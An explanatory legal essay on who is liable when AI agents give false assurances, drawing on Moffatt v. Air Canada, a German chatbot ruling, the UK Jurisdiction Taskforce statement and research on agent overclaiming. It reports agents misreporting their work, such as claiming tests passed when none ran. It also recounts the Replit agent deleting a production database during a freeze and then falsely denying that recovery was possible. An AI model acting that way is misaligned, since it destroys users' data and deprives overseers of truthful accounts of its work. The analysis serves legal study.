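# Legal liability for harms caused by an AI agent's false assurances

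## What a false assurance is and which legal claims can follow

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a file system, a database or an email account, with limited supervision. At the end of the task, and often during it, the agent produces a status report on what it has done, what it has checked or what state a system is in. Sometimes the report is wrong, and someone relies on it and skips a step that would have prevented a loss. Courts have barely begun to decide who should pay for such losses, so for now lawyers apply older rules about broken promises, careless acts, careless words and defective products.

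### How a status report misleads

As Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents*, people who delegate a task to an agent also let it decide how to interpret a loose instruction, which actions to take and how to describe the outcome. An Anthropic analysis cited in the paper found that delegated tasks rose from 27% of uses of its coding agent in January 2025 to 39% that August. People who delegate also watch the work less. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe software developers who hand off a job and come back to a report, and later agents that continue the job from the same written record. The report then becomes the main account of what happened, and it may be the only one available to a customer who has no access to the agent's logs.

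In the simplest kind of misleading report, an agent claims work it did not do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' claims with the logs of their sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass", but every command in its log was a text search through the test files, so it had run no tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but its log contained no push. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) call this overclaiming, meaning that the final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. Their test does not depend on the agent's intent or on whether the task turned out well. This is useful to lawyers because a log can often establish whether a statement was false, which is a separate question from whether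 anyone was at fault for it.

A report can also mislead by not mentioning a gap in the work. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files and then checked which files the agents had opened. Some reports didn't mention the unopened files, though they didn't claim full coverage. A reader who receives a list of defects from a security review will assume that the reviewer looked everywhere. Silence is harder to sue over than a false statement because English and American law impose no general duty to volunteer information. But both can impose liability for a half-truth, which is an accurate statement that misleads because of what it omits.

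The most awkward reports are those in which the agent did real work but claimed more than the evidence showed. In one case that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it was for the previous version, and the fix was not yet running. In another, an add-on passed a start-up test against a simulated program, and the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues note that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. This matters in court because a claimant has to prove falsity, and an unsupported claim may turn out to be true by luck. But the wording can make a claim false even then. An agent that writes "verified" is claiming that a check took place, so the claim is false if none did, even when the thing in question is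 fine.

False assurances are not rare. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 coding reports they sampled. Readers also cannot count on spotting them. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe failures of delegated agents as the hardest to notice.

A false assurance wrongly tells someone that no action is needed. The damage comes from harmful inaction, which means not taking a step that would have prevented or reduced a loss. An agent's wrong report that a backup failed is not a false assurance, because it prompts someone to check, and that person loses an hour.

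### The Replit incident

In the best-known case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Nearly everything public about the episode comes from his own posts and screenshots, and The Stack noted that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

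According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a Replit user wrote happily on 12 July about a prototype that had taken him a few hours. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, having spent over $600 on top of his $25 monthly plan. He then complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and misreporting test results. In one of those reports, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent falsely stated that almost all systems were working.

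On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted his live production database during a freeze in which he had forbidden any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When he questioned the agent, it produced a message saying that it had run a database command without permission because it had "panicked". That message deserves little weight as an explanation, since the same system had just been producing false accounts of its own work.

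The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases. It also said that it had destroyed every version and that no automatic backup existed. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and by 19 July he had reported that it worked. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback included database changes. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that users could restore a whole project with one click and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. Masad promised a refund, and Replit began separating development databases from production ones. Heise online reported that a single database had previously been used for previews, testing and live use.

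The loss was modest. The application was a demonstration, though it held real data, and Lemkin estimated that he lost around 100 hours of work. The incident is still useful because it involved two wrongs that most headlines treated as one. The agent deleted the database, which ordinary rules about careless damage can deal with, and it also made a false statement about recovery. It told Lemkin that nothing could be done, whereas a typical false assurance is that nothing needs doing, but a person who believes either one does the same thing. If he had given up on the rollback and rebuilt the records by hand, that wasted labour would have resulted from the agent's statement, not the deletion. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he "would have challenged that".

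### The parties, and two invented cases

The sentence Lemkin read came from an agent that Replit had built on Anthropic's models. Both companies count as developers, and it often matters which one a claimant is suing. The deployer is the business or person that puts the agent to work and presents it to others. Replit was also the deployer, since it offered the agent to the public under its own name, but in many disputes the deployer will be a separate firm that bought the agent from someone else. Lemkin was the relying party, the person who believes the report and acts, or fails to act, because of it. A third party is someone who never sees the report but is harmed by the relying party's inaction, as the executives and companies in the database might have been. The agent has no legal personality, so every claim must be brought against a human being or a company.

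Two invented cases show how these roles fall out.

In the backup case, an IT firm maintains a wholesaler's computers and uses an agent to run the backups. Every night the agent sends the wholesaler the message "backup completed and verified". Reassured, the wholesaler stops making its own weekly copy, which cost $8,000 a year. It also overlooks an alert that its backup storage has stopped growing. But the backups have been failing, and the nightly message is misleading about both whether the data was copied and whether the copy was checked. When a disk fails, the wholesaler loses $400,000 in rebuilding records and missed orders. The IT firm is the deployer, the wholesaler is the relying party, and a customer whose order vanished would be a third party.

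In the clinic case, an agent sends abnormal test results to patients and then reports to the staff that it has contacted every patient who had one. It has missed one patient. Because of the report, the staff don't telephone anybody, and that patient's treatment starts late. The clinic is the deployer and, through its staff, also the relying party. The patient is a third party who never read the report and had no chance to doubt it. The agent's error was to say "every", and errors of this kind are common. In Yang and colleagues' collection of false claims that agents had admitted to, the largest group claimed completeness while part of the job remained undone.

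### The claims

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on who is liable under English law for non-deliberate harm caused by AI. Leading technology barristers wrote it to explain how existing rules apply to AI, but it does not bind courts. Whittaker observes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few AI liability cases have reached judges. American and Canadian lawyers would recognise most of the same categories of claim, though German law draws some of the distinctions differently.

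A contract claim rests on a promise, so the wholesaler would look first at what the IT firm agreed to do. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce expects contract to be the main way to allocate liability among the businesses that supply and use AI. The strength of the claim depends on the kind of promise. A supplier that warrants a certain level of accuracy is in breach when the system falls short, however careful the supplier was, according to HSF Kramer's summary of the taskforce's January 2026 draft. Many service contracts promise only reasonable skill and care, so the claim depends on whether the supplier was careless. An exclusion clause, a term that removes or caps liability, may then defeat or limit the claim.

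A claimant can sue in negligence without having a contract with the defendant. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid that kind of harm to them, and breached it. They must also show that the breach caused their loss and that the loss was foreseeable. This is the patient's natural claim against the clinic. The relevant carelessness is that of the people who chose the agent, tested it or failed to monitor it, rather than the agent's own.

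Negligent misrepresentation applies the same idea to words. A claimant can recover for a loss caused by reasonably relying on a false statement made without reasonable care. English lawyers often call this "negligent misstatement", and the Misrepresentation Act 1967 adds a separate claim where a false statement led someone into a contract with the person who made it. Negligent misrepresentation fits the wholesaler well, because it read the nightly message and changed its behaviour, but fits the patient poorly, because the patient relied on nothing. The statement must also be the defendant's in some sense, which is open to dispute when an AI agent made it, although in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for what its website chatbot had told a passenger. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thinks a court is unlikely to regard the developer as the speaker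 and more likely to look to the business that uses the chatbot to deal with its customers.

Professional negligence is negligence judged by the standards of the defendant's profession. The test is whether the doctor, lawyer or accountant acted as a reasonable body of fellow professionals would have acted. The taskforce applies the same test to the use of AI as to the use of any other tool, and it considers a professional who exercises no oversight of an AI system's output likely to be negligent. A doctor at the clinic who relied on the agent's report without checking further would have to explain why competent colleagues would have done the same.

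Deceit, which American lawyers usually call fraud, requires that somebody knew the statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and meant another person to act on it. An agent's output does not supply that state of mind. The taskforce looks for enough human involvement in how the system was set up or used, but does not insist that a person reviewed the particular message. If a manager at the IT firm learned that the agent printed "verified" without checking anything, and left it running because customers liked the message, the wholesaler would have some basis for a claim. Such claims will be hard to prove, but they are valuable when they succeed because a business generally cannot use an exclusion clause to escape liability for its own fraud.

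Product liability is strict, which means the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove anyone's state of mind or lack of care. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this liability, but it generally covers AI only where the AI forms part of a physical product, and only for death, personal injury or damage to private property. On that reading, neither invented case qualifies, since both agents are pure software. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, plans to look at the point again, and the EU's new product liability directive already counts software as a product.

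### Why lost money is harder to recover than an injury

The wholesaler and the patient both suffered because of one false sentence, but the patient has a much easier claim in negligence. The wholesaler's loss is almost all pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. Its lawyers might argue that lost data is damaged property, but courts have disagreed on this point. HSF Kramer notes that English law requires a special relationship for claims of pure economic loss, in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other. Many American courts reach similar results through the economic loss rule. The main negligence provision of the German Civil Code protects life, body, health, freedom and property, but not wealth as such.

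Courts limit negligence liability for careless statements mainly because a statement can reach far more people than a careless driver can injure, and each of them may lose money by relying on it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold auditors liable in negligence to every lender who might rely on a balance sheet they had certified, because it feared that a single mistake could lead to unlimited claims. English judges are also reluctant to find a duty owed to an indeterminate class of people, and A&O Shearman expects this reluctance to protect developers of general-purpose models in particular.

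There are other reasons for the law to give less protection against financial loss than against physical injury. Businesses can bargain over financial risk in advance or insure against it, and a court that steps in afterwards may undo a price the parties had already agreed. Financial losses are also partly transfers, since an order that the wholesaler misses may go to a competitor, while nobody gains the health that a patient loses. And most people, including judges, think physical safety deserves more protection than money.

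These reasons are much weaker against a known customer than against a stranger. The IT firm's agent sent its message every night to one named business, about that business's own data, so there is little reason to fear endless claimants, and the wholesaler can fairly argue that the firm took on responsibility for what the message said. The argument about bargaining still counts against the wholesaler, because the two firms had a contract and could have agreed in it who would bear the loss from a failed backup. The patient does not need to argue that anyone took on responsibility for a message, because the harm is bodily and a clinic owes its patients a duty of care whether or not they ever see a status report.

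## Deciding whose statement it was

The wholesaler in the backup case cannot sue the agent that wrote "backup completed and verified". A court has to attribute that statement to a person or company before it can ask whether anyone was careless about it. Two decisions, one Canadian and one German, address this problem directly. Both concern chatbots on company websites, so applying them to an agent's report about its own work is an inference.

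### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. As the Civil Resolution Tribunal recounts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had "already travelled" could still claim the lower rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the site. According to that page, the airline did not accept requests after the travel was over.

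Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt a false assurance by making it seem that he could request the bereavement fare after his trip, when the airline required the request beforehand. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. An employee had told him by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying for it after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its representatives conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

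Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate legal entity is therefore his interpretation of the argument, although *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, repeats a press report that attributed it to the airline. Air Canada's actual argument was odder, and would have been a bad one even if Moffatt had been chatting with an employee, because companies are routinely liable for what their human representatives tell customers.

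Rivers answered that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He didn't discuss autonomy or the law of agency. Air Canada had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, but he didn't need that information for his reasoning.

He then went through the elements of negligent misrepresentation, citing a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The chatbot's statement was misleading, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada could not explain why the "Bereavement travel" page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable for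 much the same reason. The reliance caused a loss because Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

The finding of carelessness is the least supported of these. Rivers had no evidence about how the airline had chosen or tested the chatbot, and he inferred a lack of care from a wrong answer in a few sentences. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what chatbots say on their own sites. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms, but it never filed them, so that defence failed for lack of proof.

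Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what he believed Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. His arithmetic seems to contain two ten-dollar errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, and the decision's own figures support an award of C$670.88 before interest and fees.

The decision carries limited weight. The tribunal hears small claims, and its rulings do not bind other courts. It decided this case on written submissions, under rules that let it accept evidence a court might exclude. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Nobody made a serious case that the chatbot's words were anyone's but the airline's, so Rivers didn't have to answer one. Lawyers and legislators cite the decision mainly because they have little else to cite.

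### The Aesthetify chatbot

Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, made a serious case. Its managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". When asked in April 2025, the chatbot on its website said that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed specialist training. In reply to two follow-up questions, it called them "specialists in aesthetic medicine" and "specialists in aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

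Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify under Germany's unfair competition statute over false claims made by the company's chatbot. It won in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in May 2026 and has published the judgment. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, and that no human decision lay behind its answers because nobody controlled them individually. It added that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own web texts and FAQs, which did not contain the false claims.

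The judges accepted that no human had decided on the particular answers, but did not think this mattered. They relied on a 2021 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that assembled contracts from a user's inputs. That court had treated the software's work as the conduct of the company behind it, though no human was involved in producing any given contract. The Hamm judges conceded that the chatbot might differ from the contract software, which used text blocks that people had written in advance. But in both cases, people had decided to offer the system to customers in that form.

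The court put most weight on control, and the best evidence of Aesthetify's control was that it was able to correct the chatbot. After the association complained, the company had an instruction added to the chatbot's prompt and a filter installed to block the German word for a medical specialist, and the false answers stopped. The court concluded that the chatbot was a technical tool for talking to customers. Using a contractor did not excuse the company, because the statute makes a business responsible for those it engages.

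Since the chatbot was not a third party, the court did not need to decide whether Aesthetify had supervised it properly. It said the company would have lost on that point too, because prospective patients would obviously ask about qualifications and the problem was easy to fix. The court left open whether a company is liable for errors that users provoke with leading questions.

The reasoning about control applies fairly well to the backup case. The IT firm could stop its agent from using the word "verified" unless a separate program had confirmed the check, although no filter can make the word true. Because the firm can change what its nightly messages claim, it will struggle to argue that they are not its own statements.

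The ruling doesn't show that the wholesaler would get any money. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 per violation, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's formal warning. The association didn't have to prove that anyone had believed the chatbot or lost anything. The ruling may also be overturned, because the court gave Aesthetify permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026 and records only that the court allowed an appeal, while DLA Piper describes the case as already on appeal. Techdirt reported that a Munich court, in a temporary injunction, similarly treated Google's AI-written search summaries as Google's own content.

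### The taskforce's test

Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement "on behalf" of a person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of 7 July 2026 tries to predict how a court would decide the question.

Whittaker notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Mishcon de Reya expects courts to consider the non-binding statement on AI harms and probably to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

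In the taskforce's view, a company can be liable for negligent misstatement if it made the false statement or adopted it, or if someone else made it on the company's behalf. With a chatbot, the main question is whether the business held it out as speaking for the business. A business can also become responsible by stating or implying that what the chatbot says is correct. Slaughter and May gives the example of a business website, where a visitor may reasonably assume that the business has authorised the information and tools. A court would therefore probably treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own. *Moffatt* would be decided the same way.

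The test gives defendants more ways to avoid responsibility for a statement than *Moffatt* does. Someone who merely passes on text as AI output, without knowledge or belief about its contents, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy. A provider that clearly labels output as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed it is also less likely to count as the speaker. Even then, A&O Shearman reports, the provider may be making implied claims about how it developed and tested the tool.

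The IT firm could try to use this by adding "AI-generated, may contain errors" to its nightly message. But the wholesaler pays the firm to run backups, and the firm uses the message to report that it has. It would be strange for the firm to present the message as proof of its work and then claim it was only passing on a machine's text, with no belief about whether it was true. A label would probably give more protection to a firm that offered a general research chatbot. Adoption is simpler to prove. If a technician forwards the message with the words "all fine last night", the technician has made the claim, and the firm answers for its technician in the ordinary way.

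### An agent in law, or a tool

If a human technician had written the false message, the wholesaler could have relied on agency law or vicarious liability. Under agency law, what an agent says and does for a principal (the person represented) can bind the principal. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs even if the employer did nothing wrong. Both might seem to apply to software too, since the firm has given the technician's job to the AI agent.

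In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) use agency law as a guide to how AI agents should behave, and the comparison fits in some ways. Nobody can spell out every instruction, so the law gives a human agent implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. An assistant whose boss asks for overnight delivery may choose the courier. But if the boss sets a $100 limit and the assistant spends $150, the assistant may have to pay the extra $50. The comparison starts to break down here because software can't pay. Legal agency also begins with an agreement between two people, and software does not agree to anything. Riedl and Desai themselves warn against equating a software agent with a human one.

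The taskforce rejects vicarious liability for AI outright. An employer is vicariously liable for a wrong that somebody else has committed, and an AI system cannot commit one because it is not a person. The employer may still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, or for its own carelessness. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reasoned similarly about computer hacking in a ruling that Techdirt reported in August 2026. It held that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking statute. That holding alone does not settle the harder question of which person does it.

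The choice of theory often makes no difference. Suppose the IT firm told its agent only to copy the data, and the agent added "and verified" to its report without being told to. Agency law protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of how the principal has behaved, that the agent has authority to speak. The firm let the agent report to the wholesaler every night, so the statement would count as the firm's despite its private instructions. The taskforce's test leads to the same result, because the firm presented the agent as speaking for it.

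The results differ when the firm has been careful. Suppose it chose a well-regarded agent, tested it for months and checked a sample of its reports every week, but one false "verified" still got through. If a careless technician had written the message, the firm would be liable, however well it had trained and supervised that technician. On the taskforce's view, the firm is not liable in negligence for the agent's message, because nobody at the firm was careless. It may still have broken its contract. The wholesaler therefore loses some protection when the firm replaces the technician with software, even though the message and the reasons to believe it are the same.

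That is the best argument for treating the agent like an employee, but a court would have to decide what it means for software to be careless. It could compare the agent with a competent technician, which would make the firm liable for mistakes no such technician would make, or with other agents, which might excuse a mistake they all make. Courts applying vicarious liability have never had to decide this, because there has always been a human whose conduct they could judge.

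A technician who writes "verified" knowing that no check took place is lying, and the employer may be liable for the lie. An agent's log may show just as clearly that no check took place, but deceit requires a dishonest or reckless human, so the wholesaler may be unable to use a deceit claim to get around an exclusion clause.

Under English law, a deployer can be liable without having been careless if it owes a non-delegable duty, which means that it remains responsible for a task even if it hands the task to someone else. A&O Shearman describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, using a company's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

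Such a duty could help the patient in the clinic case, whom the agent never contacted, because the patient would not have to show that the report was anyone's statement. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) note in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* that such duties are rare. A supplier of backups is unlikely to owe one. Their summary of the leading Supreme Court case also assumes that the outside contractor was negligent. It is less clear what happens if neither the clinic nor the developer was negligent.

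### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has dealt with part of the problem by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The Senate committee's analysis cites *Moffatt* as an example of someone trying this defence, but reports no known defendant who has succeeded with it.

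The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The enacted text expressly allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim.

If the IT firm were in California, it could therefore not argue that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that the wholesaler ignored an alert, or that nobody could have foreseen this kind of false report. The second argument comes close to the forbidden one, since a lawyer who can't call the agent autonomous may call it unpredictable instead. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two. The statute covers both developers and deployers, so it does not help courts choose between them, and it does not make the agent's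 report either company's statement.

### Section 230

American defendants may also be protected by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that is the reason people generally cannot sue Facebook over what its users post. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", as quoted in Reason. Whether it protects a company from liability for its own model's output depends on whether someone else provided that output.

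In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had lost money in a penny-stock scam alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the text and images in the scammers' advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, covers the case. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. He reasoned that the scammers had supplied the idea but that, on the facts alleged, the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he applied Section 230 in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the complaint was only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by the scammers.

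The judge also rejected Meta's argument that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. He wrote that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not rely on that choice to claim ignorance. Goldman, a law professor, thinks this reasoning skipped the hard question of when a machine "knows" something.

But in June the judge dismissed *Bouck* because of the same allegation that had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense. If Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy shares, the case was about securities fraud, and a 1998 federal statute bars state-law class actions over securities fraud. So no court tested the allegations about Meta's tools against evidence.

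Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a defendant seeks early dismissal. In July 2026, Google failed to get the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by its AI dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In a nonbinding remark at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would fall outside Section 230, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*.

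Some lawyers still expect Section 230 to protect AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues for extending it to generative AI platforms, citing *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court treated recommendation algorithms as passive carriers of other people's posts. But *Taamneh* was about aiding terrorism, not Section 230, and Twitter's algorithms had not written the posts. The data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts would extend the protection as far as they could, and that some had already excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral".

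This protection is unlikely to cover a status report such as "backup completed and verified", because no outsider wrote it. The defence would be more plausible if the agent had copied the line word for word from another company's backup program. Goldman suggests roughly this reading of *Bouck*, in which Section 230 covers text that a model repeats but not text that it composes. Even a good defence now protects defendants less in the western states, because the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt criticised the ruling for weakening the statute's main benefit, which is that it ends bad cases early.

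### When the agent misleads its own deployer

In the clinic case, the false report went to the clinic's own staff. The taskforce's test doesn't help the clinic recover its losses from the mistake. The clinic put the agent to work, so if the agent was speaking for anyone, it was speaking for the clinic, which can't sue itself. That leaves the developer, but the taskforce thinks a court is unlikely to regard the developer as making statements to users.

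The clinic could use the Hamm court's reasoning about control to argue that the statement was the developer's. The developer probably wrote the instructions that shape the agent's reports and can change them with an update, so it may have more control over the wording than the clinic does. But Aesthetify both controlled its chatbot and used it to talk to its own customers. In the clinic's case, control and use are split between two companies, and the court did not say which matters more.

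A statement is easier to attribute to the developer when the developer runs the agent as a service under its own name. The Replit agent's false statement to Jason Lemkin about the rollback function is very close to *Moffatt*, since in both cases a company's software misdescribed the company's service and the company's own pages contradicted it. If Lemkin had lost money by believing the statement, he would have had little trouble showing that it was Replit's. A claim against Anthropic, which developed the underlying models, would be much harder, since nobody had presented the agent to Lemkin as speaking for Anthropic.

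Agency law does little for the clinic. A human assistant would be accountable for giving an employer a false report, but no person fills that role here. Riedl and Desai describe a related gap, where an AI agent serves the company that supplies it at its user's expense. In their example, a shopping agent buys an item for $450 when it is on sale elsewhere for $425, because the agent's supplier has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did that would breach a duty of loyalty. One could say the same of an AI agent that reports success too readily because satisfied customers keep paying for it, but no court has imposed a duty of loyalty on a developer for this reason.

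The clinic would do better to look for a statement by people at the developer. If the sales material promised that the agent "confirms every contact", the clinic can sue over that promise without asking who wrote the status report. It can also claim that the developer designed the agent carelessly. Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when operating autonomously. The clinic can make a careless design claim even if the report was not the developer's statement, but it must show that the developer owed it a duty of care.

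## Deciding whether anyone owed a duty of care

A negligence claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, as well as showing a false report, carelessness and a real loss. Judges usually decide whether a duty existed as a question of law, sometimes before anyone has looked at the agent's logs. The rules restrict claims for lost money much more than claims for bodily injury.

### When a speaker must protect someone's money

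American courts usually begin with § 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement is a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and a section becomes binding in a state only once that state's courts adopt it. Section 552 applies to anyone who, in the course of business, supplies false information "for the guidance of others in their business transactions". They are liable for financial loss if they took too little care in obtaining or communicating the information and the claimant justifiably relied on it.

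The second part of the section limits who may sue. The claimant must be a person, or one of a limited group of people, whom the supplier meant to guide or knew the recipient meant to guide. The loss must also arise from the transaction the supplier expected to influence, or from a very similar one. Some states are stricter. *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* (Gergen, 2011) cites a 1998 count of 36 states, in which 18 purported to follow the Restatement and 13 required direct or nearly direct dealings between the parties. New York requires direct contact between the supplier and the claimant.

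Gergen illustrates the need for limits with a mistake caused partly by software. In September 2008, a click on a newspaper's website put an old, undated story about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy on the site's most-viewed list. A Google program that collects news gave the story a current date. An employee of an investment advice firm passed on a summary without reading the story, and Bloomberg sent out a bulletin without checking it. Automatic trading systems began to sell, and United's shares fell from $12.30 to about $3 in 37 minutes. People had clearly been careless, but those who sold at the bottom had no claim against any of them. Working out who had relied on what, and who had been careless in turn, would have been expensive and produced many wrong answers.

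Gergen thinks the fear of unlimited claims is only part of the explanation. He argues that a speaker owes a duty when it invites reliance, which means supplying information with the apparent purpose that the recipient be able to rely on it. Bloomberg had not invited anyone to sell United shares based on one bulletin. This view is contested. Gergen resigned as the lead drafter of the American Law Institute's project on economic torts because other participants saw negligent misrepresentation as ordinary negligence, while he saw it as closer to contract. He also concedes that the law of negligent misrepresentation works poorly when machines make decisions using information that other machines produced. If the wholesaler's own software had read the nightly backup message and cancelled the weekly copy, a court would have to ask whether anyone had invited a program to rely on that message.

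English law was slower to allow these claims. As Skrine's *Mind Your Words* recounts, in 1951 the Court of Appeal held by two to one that there could be no recovery for economic loss unless the parties had a contractual or fiduciary relationship. The House of Lords, then the highest court, abandoned that limit in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, so its bank asked Heller, the client's bank. Heller gave a favourable reference, the client failed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

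The agency lost because Heller had given the reference "without responsibility", but the judges said that Heller could otherwise have owed it a duty. Lord Morris thought a duty arises when someone with a special skill undertakes to apply it for another person who relies on it, even if they have no contract. Lord Devlin looked for a relationship "equivalent to contract". *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* quotes his description of the responsibility as "voluntarily accepted or undertaken", either for a whole relationship, such as that of solicitor and client, or for one transaction.

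Section 552 focuses on whom the speaker meant to guide, and *Hedley Byrne* on what responsibility the speaker assumed. Both exclude strangers who happen to come across a statement. English courts have used this approach to hold that auditors owe no duty to potential buyers of a company, even though anyone can foresee that buyers will read its accounts.

### The wholesaler's claim

If the nightly message counts as the IT firm's own statement, the firm very probably owed the wholesaler a duty on either test. It knew who would read "backup completed and verified", what data the message was about and why the wholesaler cared. The message is also the direct contact that New York requires. A contract between the two does not necessarily exclude the duty. Jasper Wong, writing in the English Bar's magazine *Counsel*, treats it as well established that someone who gives advice or information under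 a contract owes a parallel duty in negligence. Many American states use the economic loss rule to limit such parties to claims under their contract, though some make an exception for negligent misrepresentation.

Unlike *Hedley Byrne*, section 552 requires the loss to come from reliance in a "transaction", and not copying one's own data is hardly a transaction. The wholesaler should therefore emphasise that it stopped paying $8,000 a year for a weekly copy, which looks like a purchasing decision that the message influenced. Its failure to look into the storage alert is harder to describe as a purchasing decision. An English court would be more interested in the purpose of the message, and a backup confirmation is meant to tell the customer that its data is safe.

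The customer whose order vanished has no realistic claim for lost profit on either side of the Atlantic. The IT firm did not address the message to that customer and had no reason to think the wholesaler would pass it on.

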